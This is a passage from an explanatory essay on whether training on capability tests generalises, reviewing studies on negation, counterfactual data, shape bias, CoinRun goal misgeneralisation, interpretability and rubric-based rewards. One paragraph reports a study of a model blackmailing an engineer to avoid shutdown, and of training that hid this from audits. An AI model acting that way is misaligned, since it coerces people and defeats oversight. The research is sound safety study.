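The gain is large, but it comes from one team and one task, and people who had already spent weeks on a model's faults would probably write better tests the second time.

*Adaptive Testing of Computer Vision Models* (Gao, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) applied the same idea to photographs and included a control that the AdaTest experiments lacked. Users searched a collection of five billion images for situations in which a strong ImageNet classifier failed, such as photos of lemons next to tea, which it often labelled consommé. The researchers fine-tuned the classifier on 600 of the images, covering 30 such situations and six kinds of object. The control used 600 images from a plain search for the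 same six objects.

| Test images | Before | Ordinary images of the objects | Images from the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| New images of the 30 situations | 72.6 | 82.5 | 91.2 |
| ImageNet | 88.4 | 88.5 | 88.4 |
| The six objects in five out-of-distribution datasets | 78.0 | 82.1 | 84.0 |

Accuracy did not fall on ImageNet or in closely related situations, such as actual consommé. The total gain on the out-of-distribution datasets was 6.0 points. Any extra images of the six objects would have provided 4.1 of those points, and the capability tests added the other 1.9. Most of the improvement in the pedestrian experiment also came from adding varied images. Gao and colleagues used only six kinds of object and one round of testing, so more rounds might have added more.

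### Experiments on recent language models

BERT and RoBERTa are now outdated, and nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with left-out functionality classes on a current large language model, though newer studies cover parts of the question.

Large models still have trouble with negation when a question uses it in an unusual way. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (Yoon, Lim and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models by negating questions they had answered correctly, as in "What is not the capital of Spain?" Any city except Madrid would be correct, but the models repeated their original answer in 37% to 71% of cases. GPT-5.6 Luna did so in 52% and Claude Sonnet 5 in about 40%. Models repeated an answer more often when they had been more confident in it.

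Yoon and colleagues then built a training loss from pairs of original and negated questions. Like the loss for a directional test, it requires the model's preference to move away from the original answer, and to move further when the model was more confident. Training with this loss reduced the failures and damaged general capabilities less than standard fine-tuning did. The improvement is on questions from the same six benchmarks, negated in the same four ways, so it concerns a behaviour that the training covered. In the shop example, this would be like passing on new sentences made from an old template.

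*Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) also found that training on one ability can weaken another. Fine-tuning a language model on pairs of sentences involving negation and hedging made it better at negation but worse at arithmetic word problems. In a more general controlled study, *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (2025), Lampinen and Chaudhry found that large models can generalise surprisingly narrowly from fine-tuning, and often generalised more flexibly when the same information was in the prompt. Fine-tuning worked better when the training data also included inferences that a model had drawn from information in its prompt. If this holds for test suites, which Lampinen and Chaudhry did not study, developers might do better to train on what follows from a test as well as on the test itself.

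### Teaching to the test

One objection to training on capability tests is that it is teaching to the test. A school that drills its pupils on past exam papers will raise their marks, but the marks become a worse measure of what the pupils know. Similarly, if the shop trains its model on its negation tests, a high pass rate on those tests is weaker evidence that the model can handle negation.

Experiments with left-out classes answer part of this objection, because they measure how much of the improvement extends beyond the classes used in training. For sentiment, some of it did. A model can't have memorised tests about negation if its training data had none. But the same people wrote the left-out tests, often with similar templates and always with the same labelling rules, so a model can also improve by adapting to their habits. The experiments also measure only how well training on some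 classes prepares a model for another class in the suite, while the shop needs to know about behaviours that its developers never thought of.

In the experiments, the researchers trained a separate model for each class they left out, but a team that trains its final classifier on the whole suite has no tests left for checking it. The team can permanently hold back some classes and give up whatever the classifier would have learned from them, or it can write new tests after each round of training. Ribeiro and Lundberg prefer the second option because writing tests takes less work with AdaTest.

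*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic trained against an evaluation in which a model could, for example, blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. The evaluation tests conduct rather than competence at a task, but developers face the same choice about whether to train on it. The team generated scenarios much like those in the evaluation and trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant behaved well. This reduced the rate of misconduct only from 22% to 15%. Training on transcripts in which the assistant also explained its reasons reduced it to about 3%, and using more of these transcripts reduced it to about 1%.

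However, training on scenarios like those in the evaluation did not reduce misconduct on separate automated audits. Kutasov and colleagues call such training risky because it makes misconduct harder to detect without making it much rarer in general. They got an equally large improvement on the evaluation from a far smaller dataset that looked nothing like it, in which users described their own ethical dilemmas and the assistant gave careful advice. The model trained on this advice also did best on the audits. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. Without a final step in which Claude rewrote the responses to fit Anthropic's written principles, the model misbehaved 19% of the time on the evaluation.

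## Whether passing a test shows that the intended structure was learned

Suppose the kitchenware shop has trained a classifier on its negation tests, and the classifier now passes 98% of new ones. This shows that the classifier gives the right answers on sentences like these. It doesn't show that the classifier works out which words "not" applies to, or that it will do so in a long review from a hotel guest. The classifier may just reverse its answer whenever it finds "not", like the shortcut in the thousand-classifier example. Or it may handle negation properly in short sentences but just count pleasant and unpleasant words in long reviews.

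A pass rate depends only on the model's answers to a finite set of inputs, T. If two functions f and g satisfy f(x) = g(x) for every x in T, they get the same score under any scoring rule, even if they disagree on every other input. More varied tests can distinguish them, but only if someone thinks of the other function the model might have learned. Examining the model's internals can provide further evidence by showing whether the computation behind the right answers also takes place on unlabelled inputs.

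Ilievski, Hammer and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Generalisation Between Humans and Machines*, hold that for people working with an AI system, it is generally enough if the results of its generalisation match human concepts, even if the process doesn't. That seems right but incomplete. Two classifiers that agreed on every possible review would be equally useful to the shop, but the shop can't check every review, so it needs some reason to expect right answers on the rest. Knowing how the classifier works could provide one.

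### Reviews edited to reverse their label

One way to teach a model which parts of a text matter is to change only those parts. In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) paid crowd workers to reverse the sentiment of about 2,400 film reviews while keeping each review coherent and making no unnecessary changes. One worker changed the "worst" scene in a sports film to the "wildest" and raised the rating from three stars to eight. Others inserted "supposed to be" before "fantastic", or put sarcastic quotation marks around praise.

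The rewritten copies weaken shortcuts that nobody has identified. Suppose 100 reviews mention "horror" and 70 of them are negative. The word expresses no opinion, so the workers leave it unchanged. Adding the rewritten copies, which have the opposite labels, gives 200 reviews with "horror", of which 100 are negative, so the word no longer predicts the label. The same happens to every other word that the workers leave unchanged. A simple linear classifier gave large weights to "horror" and "romantic" in the original data, but these words stopped being predictive in the combined data.

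The rewritten reviews also work as a capability test. The table shows accuracy in percent for a linear classifier and for BERT.

| Training data | Linear, original reviews | Linear, rewritten reviews | BERT, original reviews | BERT, rewritten reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,700 original | 80.0 | 51.0 | 87.4 | 82.2 |
| 1,700 rewritten | 58.3 | 91.2 | 80.4 | 90.8 |
| 3,400 original | 85.1 | 54.3 | 90.2 | 86.1 |
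| 1,700 of each | 83.7 | 87.3 | 88.5 | 95.1 |

The linear classifier trained on original reviews did no better than chance on the rewritten ones. BERT lost only five points, perhaps because its pretraining included text in which the shortcuts don't hold.

High accuracy on rewritten film reviews could still come from learning the workers' habits, so Kaushik and colleagues also tested the models on text from other sources. After training on a mix of original and rewritten film reviews, BERT's accuracy was 85.1% on Amazon product reviews, 82.9% on tweets and 89.4% on Yelp reviews. Training on the same number of original reviews gave 80.0%, 79.3% and 85.3%. Across five types of model and three sources, the mixed data did better in 14 of 15 comparisons. This is close to what the shop wants, since adding rewritten film reviews usually improved accuracy on other kinds of text. But the paper gives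 a single figure for each comparison, so the variation between random seeds is unknown.

### When edited data do not help

Kaushik and colleagues also collected edited sentence pairs for natural language inference, but these were much less useful. Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020), in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, trained RoBERTa on 8,300 pairs, most of them edited, and compared it with RoBERTa trained on random samples of 8,300 ordinary pairs. The edited data gave no advantage on pairs from other kinds of text, although it did give better results than the 1,700 original pairs that the workers had started from.

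Huang and colleagues suggest that the edited set's lower variety may be the reason. It contained about 42,500 different four-word sequences, compared with about 60,200 in the ordinary pairs, because a lightly edited sentence repeats most of the original. They see no obvious value in paying for edits if an edit takes a worker as long as a new example. On the test that adds "and false is not true" to a sentence, the model trained on edited data did worse than either of the others.

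In *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, Joshi and He (2021) explain such failures with a small linear model. Each input has intended features, which always relate to the label in the same way, and spurious features, whose relation to the label can change. A complete edit changes every intended feature to a value typical of the opposite label and leaves the spurious features unchanged. Each spurious feature, such as "horror", then occurs equally often with both labels, and the best linear model gives it zero weight. But if workers edit only some of the intended features, the unedited ones also occur equally often with both labels, so the model gives them zero weight even though they would have been useful.

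Partial edits can therefore be worse than none. In the case that Joshi and He analyse, the intended and spurious features carry equally strong signals. Let a be the share of the intended signal that the edits cover, with strength measured by the squared mean. On data where the spurious features are uninformative, the expected squared difference between the trained model's output and the ideal model's is

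(1 − a) / (2(1 + a)) with edits, and 1/6 without.

Edits that cover 30% of the signal give an error of 0.27, which is worse than 0.17 without edits, while edits that cover 80% reduce it to 0.06. The break-even point is 50%. (Joshi and He put it at about 77%, but the model as they define it gives 50%.)

They then looked for the same effect in real data. They sorted the workers' edits by type and trained RoBERTa on sets of 1,400 examples, each half original pairs and half edits of one type. The table shows percent accuracy, averaged over five seeds, on tests made from different types of edit.

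| Training data | Words replaced | Words inserted | Quantifier changed | Negation changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs | 75.2 | 74.9 | 74.4 | 69.3 |
| Words replaced | 79.7 | 68.6 | 69.9 | 66.0 |
| Words inserted | 67.8 | 79.3 | 66.3 | 55.0 |
| Phrases replaced | 77.1 | 76.4 | 71.3 | 66.8 |

Training on insertions improved accuracy on new insertions by four points but lowered accuracy on negation by 14 points. Training on phrase replacements, a broader kind of edit, caused smaller losses. The pattern was weaker on a question-answering dataset, where training on word replacements also improved accuracy on changed quantifiers.

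Joshi and He also kept the number of examples at 1,400 while adding more types of edit, and accuracy on other kinds of text rose with each addition. Edited data did about as well as ordinary data for the pretrained model BERT (60.2% against 59.7%) but worse for RoBERTa (70.0% against 73.8%), perhaps because RoBERTa could already learn the relevant features from ordinary pairs. They also confirmed that the edits had strengthened an old shortcut, the association between negation words and contradiction. Contradictions made up an even larger share of the pairs with a negation word than before, and accuracy on pairs that break this association fell by about eight points.

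These results are consistent with the model learning to use the features that people changed and to ignore those they left alone, which helps when the changed features are most of what matters. Film reviews may be an easier case because a worker usually has to change several expressions of opinion to reverse a whole review. Larger edits may help further. *NeuroCounterfactuals* (Howard, Singer and colleagues, 2022) used a language model to write reversed reviews with larger changes than a minimal edit allows. Training on these reviews improved sentiment classification on both familiar and unfamiliar data, in some settings by more than training on hand-written edits did. If the shop commissions rewritten reviews, it should make sure that the workers don't all just replace "good" with "bad", because the classifier might then learn to ignore "not".

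### Shape and texture

Photographs of cats have both the outline of a cat and the texture of its fur. A classifier could use either, and ordinary test images would not reveal which. To find out, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, for example a cat with an elephant's skin. They used objects and textures that four standard image classifiers had all recognised correctly on their own. They made 1,280 of these cue-conflict images and counted how often people and models named the shape or the texture:

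shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

Shape bias was calculated only from answers that matched either the image's shape or its texture. People had a shape bias of 95.9%, compared with 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% to 42.9% for the other three classifiers. People and models had agreed on nearly all the ordinary images, but they evidently recognised them in different ways.

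Geirhos and colleagues then tried to change what the model relied on. They repainted every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer indicated the object. They checked this with a network limited to patches of 9 by 9 pixels. Its top five predictions included the right answer for 70% of ordinary photographs but only 10% of repainted ones. A ResNet-50 trained on the repainted images got 79% of them right by the same measure, and its shape bias rose to 81%.

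It was also more robust to most kinds of image damage, though not to blurring. Training a network on both repainted and ordinary photographs reduced its score on a standard measure of corruption error from 76.7 to 69.3, even though the training images included none of those corruptions. Geirhos and colleagues attributed this to the use of shape, which noise and bad weather disturb less than they disturb texture. If they were right, a cue-conflict test would detect a reliance on shape that also makes a model more reliable on other data.

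The repainting changed the network's use of shape, but it also gave the network far more varied images. In *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?*, Mummadi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2021) separated these two effects by training networks on line drawings of object edges, which show shape without texture or painting style. They used 20 ImageNet classes and a smaller ResNet. All the networks in the table had about 87% accuracy on ordinary photographs, and all had ordinary photographs somewhere in their training.

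| Training images | Shape answers, out of 100 | Texture answers, out of 100 | Accuracy on damaged images (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs only | 11 | 39 | 64.7 |
| Repainted photographs | 34 | 2 | 77.6 |
| Edge drawings | 46 | 15 | 62.0 |
| Repainted edge drawings | 55 | 6 | 71.8 |
| Edge drawings and repainted photographs | 62 | 5 | 71.6 |
| Photographs blended with repainted edge drawings | 22 | 13 | 79.0 |

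The network trained with edge drawings gave four times as many shape answers as the one trained only on photographs, but it was less accurate on damaged images. The most robust network gave the second-fewest shape answers, after the one trained only on photographs. Across the six networks, shape answers and accuracy on damaged images were almost uncorrelated (about −0.04). Mummadi and colleagues concluded that the variety of styles caused the robustness and that the shape bias was mostly a by-product. They tested only artificial damage, so using shape might still help with other changes, such as unfamiliar materials.

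In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) question whether the cue-conflict test measures reliance on texture. They point out that the "texture" in these images often includes colour and pieces of outline, and that it covers the background as well as the object. Participants in the original experiment also answered by clicking on small silhouettes, which may have drawn their attention to shape. In their own experiment, the researchers removed one kind of information at a time instead of setting cues against each other. To disrupt overall shape, they cut each photograph into nine large tiles and shuffled them. To disrupt local shape, they did the same with 36 small tiles. To reduce texture, they smoothed the image while mostly preserving its edges.

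A conventionally trained ResNet-50 kept 80% of its original accuracy when image texture was reduced and 83% when images were cut into large tiles and shuffled, but only 28% when the tiles were small. With small tiles, people kept 76% and a ResNet-50 trained with modern methods kept 62%, so the conventional model's weakness comes at least partly from its training. Burgert and colleagues conclude that these networks rely mainly on local shape.

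The comparison between texture and shape is slightly uneven because, by the study's own measures, smoothing left about half of the texture, while shuffling 36 tiles left less than a fifth of the shape. Stronger smoothing might have reduced accuracy more. The disagreement is also partly about definitions. Geirhos and colleagues counted a surface covered with many small bottles as a "bottle texture", but a single bottle is surely a local shape. The findings consistently show that an ordinary ResNet-50 can usually do without an object's overall outline.

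Several research groups spent seven years getting this far with one question about one family of models. The models did behave as the cue-conflict tests showed, but the name "shape bias" suggested a particular internal basis for that behaviour, and the robustness results suggested that this basis was useful elsewhere. Later experiments cast doubt on both suggestions. A shop that calls a test "negation" takes a similar risk, because the name describes what the developers meant to test, and the classifier may have passed for another reason.

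### Agents that ran past the coin

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco and colleagues, 2022) describes an unusually clear example from reinforcement learning, which trains an agent by rewarding it for what it achieves. The example uses CoinRun, a simple platform game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. A program generates new levels, so researchers can test an agent on levels it has never played. In the usual version, the coin is always at the far right end of the level.

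Agents trained on this version played new levels of the same kind well. When the researchers put the coin somewhere else, the agents still jumped over obstacles competently, but they usually ran to the end of the level, often straight past the coin. They would have scored very well on a capability suite for jumping. They would also have scored very well on any number of held-out levels with the coin at the end, because "go to the coin" and "go to the end" lead to the same actions in those levels.

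A little arithmetic shows why the training could not correct this. Let q be the share of training levels with a randomly placed coin, and m the chance that an agent heading for the end misses the coin on such a level. Compared with an equally skilled agent that heads for the coin, it fails on an additional share of levels equal to

q × m

If q = 0, this is zero, however many levels the agent plays. If q is 2% and m is 50%, the agent fails on an extra 1% of levels. A developer might not notice such a small difference in the average score, but training can act on it because the error is always in the same direction. When Langosco and colleagues increased the share of levels with a randomly placed coin, the agents went for the coin more often, and even a few percent made a marked difference.

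A small number of capability tests mixed into training data can be enough if they distinguish two rules that both fit the rest of the data. But the developers must know which rules to distinguish. Even an agent that collects randomly placed coins might have learned to go to the coin when it is visible and otherwise to the end of the level. Distinguishing that rule from one that searches for the coin would require levels without a coin in view.

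### Features that are already present

A few cases may also be enough because the model often already computes the features it needs. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson tested this in their 2022 paper *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*. One of their tasks was like Shao and colleagues' bird example, except that only 95% of the land birds and water birds appeared on their usual backgrounds. Models trained on these images make many mistakes on water birds in forests.

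The final layer of such a network computes

f(x) = w · φ(x)

where φ(x) is a list of features that the earlier layers extract from the image, and w contains the weight of each feature. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 in the normal way, froze φ, and retrained only w on a small set of images in which the background did not predict the kind of bird. This changes about 4,000 of the network's more than 20 million parameters. Accuracy on the hardest combination of bird and background rose from about 75% to about 93%. The network must already have extracted good information about the birds, and the final layer had given the background too much weight.

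Mummadi and colleagues had found something similar in their study of shape. They froze most of a network trained on ordinary photographs and adjusted only the numbers that rescale and shift its features after each layer. Adjusting these on blurred images raised accuracy on blurred images from 43% to 77%, and adjusting them on repainted images raised the number of shape answers on 400 cue-conflict images from 63 to 130. They concluded that ordinary training produces shape-based and robust features but gives them little weight. The evidence is weaker than in the bird experiment because adjustments in the early layers can change what the later layers compute. They also tested on the same kinds of damage they trained on, and they present the experiment only as a way of studying the network.

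If this is common, steering a model towards the intended structure often means adjusting how much it uses the features it already has, which is far easier than teaching it new ones. This would explain how Liu and colleagues could repair some failures of an entailment model with 100 examples. It would also explain why narrow edits do harm, since they can reduce the weight of good features as easily as bad ones. But reweighting can't supply a missing feature. The BERT model that needed 10,000 examples to compare numbers, and still did badly outside the range it was trained on, probably had no general feature for size to begin with.

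The shop could diagnose its classifier by retraining only the last layer on a few hundred varied negation tests, which takes little compute. If this also fixes negation in real reviews, the classifier already encoded the information it needed. If only the test sentences improve, the last layer probably relies on a feature that identifies the tests.

### Looking inside the model

Finding information inside a model does not show that the model uses it. For example, the kidney model encoded the hour of a blood test even when it was given no time stamps, but it may not have used the hour in its warnings. To find out, researchers have to change the internal values that encode the information and see whether the output changes.

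Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, used such interventions to predict when Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a language model with eight billion parameters, would answer wrongly. In one of their tasks, the model has to say whether an item's price lies between two limits. A correct method compares the price with each limit and answers "yes" if it passes both comparisons. The method works as follows:

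1. On ordinary questions that the model answers correctly, find the part of its internal activity that carries an intermediate result, such as the outcome of a comparison. Copying this part from one question to another should change the answer in the way the correct method predicts.
2. For a new question, copy the same part of the model's activity into its processing of several of the old questions.
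3. Count how often the output is what the method predicts. A high share suggests that the model is still using the method, so its answer to the new question is probably right.

This approach doesn't require knowing the right answer to the new question. The table compares it with the model's own confidence and with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict correctness from the model's activity at the end of the question. Each figure is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For confidence, the table gives the best of four versions.

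| Change to the questions | Confidence | Probe | Copying internal activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prices in another currency format | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| People's names from another language | 0.77 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Different worked examples before a factual question | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Distracting text in a multiple-choice exam | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.81 |

The probe had scored 0.96 on ordinary price questions, so it had learned something that stopped being informative when the currency changed. Copying internal activity was the best method on eight of the ten changes that Huang and colleagues tried. This is probably the most direct evidence available on whether a model relies on the same basis elsewhere.

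The method is demanding because somebody must already know a correct procedure for the task and find where the model carries it out. The team took its procedures from earlier research. The method's search also assumes that the model stores each intermediate result in a simple linear form, which is not always true. The advantage was smallest on the multiple-choice exam, whose questions range from law to algebra and share little besides their format. All the changes left the task the same. The team predicted whether individual answers were right, but did not use the scores to choose between models or to train better ones.

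For negation, the shop would look for a part of the classifier's activity that records whether a piece of praise is negated. It could then copy that activity from the classifier's processing of unlabelled hotel reviews into its processing of kitchenware reviews with known labels, and check whether the answers flip when they should. A classifier that only spots the word "not" would have no such part, though the search could seem to find one if the two rules gave the same result on every review it used.

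Like a capability test, an interpretation of a model's internals rests on a finite set of inputs. In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) give the example of a neuron in a translation model that becomes active whenever the model chooses a masculine word for a doctor. If every doctor in the data is male and every male person is a doctor, the neuron could represent either "doctor" or "male", and no experiment on those data could distinguish the two. The neuron would be evidence of bias if it represented "doctor", but not if it represented "male". They also cite a feature that researchers had linked to refusals in chat conversations, but the link did not hold when the model processed ordinary web text.

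Lee and colleagues argue that interpretability could become a proper form of evaluation if its claims were falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. They rate four common families of methods against these standards, and none meets all three. Attention maps, which show the words a model gives most weight to when processing text, meet none of them. Probes clearly meet the standard for reproducibility and get a "maybe" on the other two. Lee and colleagues made these judgements in a position paper, without running experiments.

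Internal evidence is still useful if a developer treats it as one more test that can fail. It matters most for models that may recognise a test and behave differently on it, because their answers alone could be misleading. If the shop finds a neuron that seems to track negation in its 60 test sentences, it should predict how the neuron will respond to "not only good but cheap" and to a rambling hotel review, and then check.

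## Tests and written specifications for large language models

The kitchenware shop could also have a large language model write replies to its reviews. A test for such a model can't list the right outputs, because a complaint about a leaking kettle has countless good replies. It can only check for what all good replies have in common, such as naming the product or not promising a refund that the shop won't pay. However, the shop can state its requirements in the prompt, the text the model receives before it answers. For example, it can write there that "cold" is praise for a fridge, which nobody could explain to a BERT classifier.

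### A training distribution without a clear edge

The shop trained its classifiers on kitchenware reviews, so hotel reviews were plainly out-of-distribution. A model trained on much of the internet has been trained on hotel reviews too, and possibly on some published capability tests. If it handles negation well in a hotel review, the shop can't easily tell whether the model has generalised or was trained on a very similar example.

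In *User Behavior Prediction as a Generic, Robust, Scalable, and Low-Cost Evaluation Strategy*, Saha and Choudhury (2025) note that GPT-3's training data included parts of its test data. Outsiders rarely know exactly what a model was pretrained on, and developers usually keep the data for later training stages private. Saha and Choudhury prefer to test whether a model can predict what particular people will choose next. They tried this with films and music, but the film ratings came from a public dataset that researchers have used heavily for years, so a model's training data could have included some of those too.

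A more modest approach is to count a requirement as "unseen" if developers left it out of one stage of training that they control, as Luz de Araujo and Roth did with functionalities. This shows whether training at that stage generalizes to the omitted requirements, even if the pretraining data included similar ones.

### From a requirement to a reward

Suppose the shop requires each reply to name the product the customer reviewed. For a kettle review, the simplest check is a program that returns 1 if the reply contains the word "kettle" and 0 if it doesn't. This check is fast and consistent, but it fails a reply that uses only the kettle's brand name and passes one that just repeats the word "kettle".

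The shop could instead phrase the requirement as a question, "Does the reply name the product?", and have a second language model, called a judge, answer it. A list of such questions is a checklist, which researchers often call a rubric if the questions also have weights. Viswanathan and colleagues (2025), in *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, ask the judge 25 times for a score from 0 to 100 and average the scores. Where a program can check a requirement exactly, they average the program's result (0 or 100) with the judge's score.

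One of their examples shows why they use both. The task was to translate "Hello how are you doing?" into Spanish, and one response was a jumble of fragments from several languages. The program gave it 100, and so did a judge without a checklist. It got 0 from a judge whose checklist covered whether the text was in Spanish and whether it was an accurate and complete translation.

To train on these scores, Viswanathan and colleagues sample two responses to each request and take the weighted average of each response's item scores. Suppose naming the product has a weight of 60 and addressing the complaint has a weight of 100. A response that scores 98 and 90 on these items gets (60 × 98 + 100 × 90)/160 = 93. "Thank you for your feedback", with scores of 2 and 10, gets 7. Training then makes the first response more likely relative to the second.

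Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, use the score directly as a reward in reinforcement learning. For a prompt x and a response ŷ, the reward is

r(x, ŷ) = Σ w_j c_j(x, ŷ) / Σ w_j

where c_j is 1 if the response satisfies item j and 0 otherwise, and w_j is the item's weight. Each c_j does the same job as the expectation function of a capability test. The model writes 16 responses to each prompt, and training makes those with above-average rewards more likely. With a single item that a program can check, this becomes what researchers call reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

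With these weights, a reply that fails an essential item can score as high as one that meets it. Gunjal and colleagues give essential items a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7, optional ones 0.3, and pitfalls to avoid 0.9. Suppose addressing the complaint is essential, naming the product is important, thanking the customer is optional, and promising a refund is a pitfall. A reply that addresses the complaint and promises no refund, but omits the product and the thanks, gets 1.9/2.9, or 0.66. A reply that ignores the complaint but gets everything else right also gets 0.66. In their experiments, showing the judge the whole rubric and asking for one score from 1 to 10 worked better overall than adding up the weights.

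### Constraints left out of training

*Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest test of whether such training carries over. It studies constraints on a response that a short program can check, such as mentioning a word at least three times. The most popular benchmark of this kind, IFEval, has 25 types of constraint, and many leading models scored above 80% on it, including some with as few as two billion parameters.

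Pyatkin and colleagues wrote 58 new types of constraint, such as writing two statements for every question, and added them to unpublished user requests. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored below 50% on the resulting benchmark, IFBench. The team concluded that most models had overfitted to the 25 familiar types. However, they also chose the new constraints to be challenging, so the low scores don't measure overfitting alone.

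They then trained models with reinforcement learning on IFEval's constraints and 29 other types of constraint, none of which appear in IFBench. The table shows the results for an eight-billion-parameter version of Tülu 3. AlpacaEval uses ordinary requests and measures how often a judge prefers a model's answers to those of a reference model.

| Benchmark | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval, types included in the training | 81.1 | 92.2 |
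| IFBench, types left out | 25.5 | 44.6 |
| AlpacaEval | 33.5 | 21.3 |
| Arithmetic word problems (GSM8K) | 84.3 | 83.2 |

The gain on IFBench is far larger than chance would explain with 300 prompts, so the training carried over to unseen constraints. But the training removed 59% of the failures on the constraint types it covered and only 26% on those it left out. The same team designed both sets of constraints, and wrote the training set to teach basic skills such as copying, counting and formatting, which IFBench also tests. The result therefore shows transfer between different constraints that need related skills. In a separate comparison of training methods, the same kind of training raised the IFEval score to 89.7 but the IFBench score only to 30.6, so a high score on familiar constraints does not guarantee a high score on new ones.

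Variety in the training data helped. Training on prompts with up to five or six constraints worked better than training on prompts with fewer, even though the benchmarks never combine that many. When a constraint contained a number, such as a maximum number of sentences, training on one range and testing on another gave consistently lower scores. Training on a wider range that included the test values did as well as training on the test range itself, and often better. Rozen and colleagues had seen a similar limit when BERT learned to compare numbers.

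The form of the training conversations had a large effect on scores. In some training examples, the constraint was part of the original request; in others, the model had to rewrite an earlier answer to satisfy it. An instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters scored 45.9 on IFBench's ordinary requests after training on the first kind, 34.7 after the second, and 54.8 after both.

Base models, which have had no assistant training, also scored higher on IFBench than their instruction-tuned versions when they wrote out their reasoning before answering. For Qwen2.5, the base model scored 53.7 and the instruction-tuned version scored 45.9. It is hard to know how much of the difference came from the reasoning, because the two runs also had different starting points and length limits.

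Another training method, *VerIF* (2025), used both program checks and a judge, and covered five types of constraint: length, keywords, format, content and style. Performance improved on most IFEval constraint types, including types outside these five. On IFEval, whose constraints programs can check, the full method scored 84.5, against 76.2 without the programs and 74.7 without the judge. On CFBench, a second benchmark of instruction constraints, leaving out the judge cut the score from 72 to 59, but leaving out the programs made little difference (73). Program checks seem to help mainly with requirements that a program can check.

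### Checklists and rubrics on new requests

Most of what the shop wants from a reply can't be put into a short program. Viswanathan and colleagues instead had a 72-billion-parameter model write checklists for 130,000 real user requests, and used the checklists to train the seven-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They compared this with feedback from the same judge without a checklist, and from Skywork, a reward model trained on human preferences to give each response a single score.

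| Benchmark | Before | Judge alone | Skywork | Checklists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval, strict scoring of whole prompts | 72.5 | 68.9 | 68.0 | 72.6 |
| InFoBench, share of requirements met | 78.1 | 76.1 | 82.0 | 84.1 |
| FollowBench, share of responses that meet every constraint | 71.4 | 70.3 | 69.5 | 75.3 |
| Arena-Hard, win rate | 51.3 | 51.0 | 55.1 | 54.6 |
| AlpacaEval, win rate | 33.5 | 28.8 | 44.8 | 36.2 |

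The comparison with the judge alone is the most informative because both columns use the same 72-billion-parameter model as the judge. Feedback from the judge alone slightly harmed the model, but splitting each request into separate questions made the feedback helpful. Checklists were also the only kind of feedback that lowered no score, although Skywork did much better on AlpacaEval. The benchmarks contain new requests, but nobody held out whole types of requirement, so this is weaker evidence about unseen behaviours than IFBench provides. The paper gives one result per method and reports moderate variation between runs on IFEval, where the gain under strict scoring is negligible.

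The results also depended on how the model wrote the checklist. In the simpler method, it read the request and listed its requirements. In the other, it also saw responses of varying quality and listed ways a response could fail. Checklists based on possible failures led to a score of 75.3 on FollowBench, compared with 72.8 for the simpler ones, and the two kinds did equally well on InFoBench. Similarly, the shop's developers would learn more from reading bad replies than from rereading their instructions.

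Gunjal and colleagues ran experiments in medicine and science. In one, they trained models on 3,500 prompts from HealthBench, a benchmark of clinical conversations with rubrics written by doctors, and tested them on 1,000 others.

| Training signal | Score on the held-out conversations (%) |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4 |
| Judge's score alone | 23.9 |
| Judge's score, given a reference answer | 31.7 |
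| Rubrics written by a model without reference answers | 32.0 |
| Rubrics written by a model from reference answers | 35.9 |
| Rubrics written by people | 34.8 |

The rubric format by itself improves a lot on a judge's unaided score, but giving the judge a good reference answer and no rubric helps nearly as much. The paper calls even its weakest rubric method significantly better than the judge with a reference answer, though the scores are 32.0 and 31.7. Rubrics that a model wrote from reference answers did about as well as those written by people, so the answers seem to have contained most of the experts' knowledge. In the main experiments, a fixed list of general criteria, such as being concise and correct, did worse than rubrics written for each prompt.

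Rubric training in science also improved accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice exam, by up to 7% relative to training on a judge's score alone. This is useful evidence because the exam has correct answers and needs no judge. HealthBench scores depend on a judge, and the experiments used the same model, GPT-4o-mini, to give rewards during training and grades afterwards. A model that learned to exploit that judge's weaknesses would therefore also score higher on HealthBench.

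The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) concludes that rubrics work best as a complement to exact checks. It describes one study in which a mixture of the two beat either alone, and another in which rubrics penalised spurious steps in mathematical reasoning that a check of the final answer would have accepted.

### Stating the behaviour in the prompt

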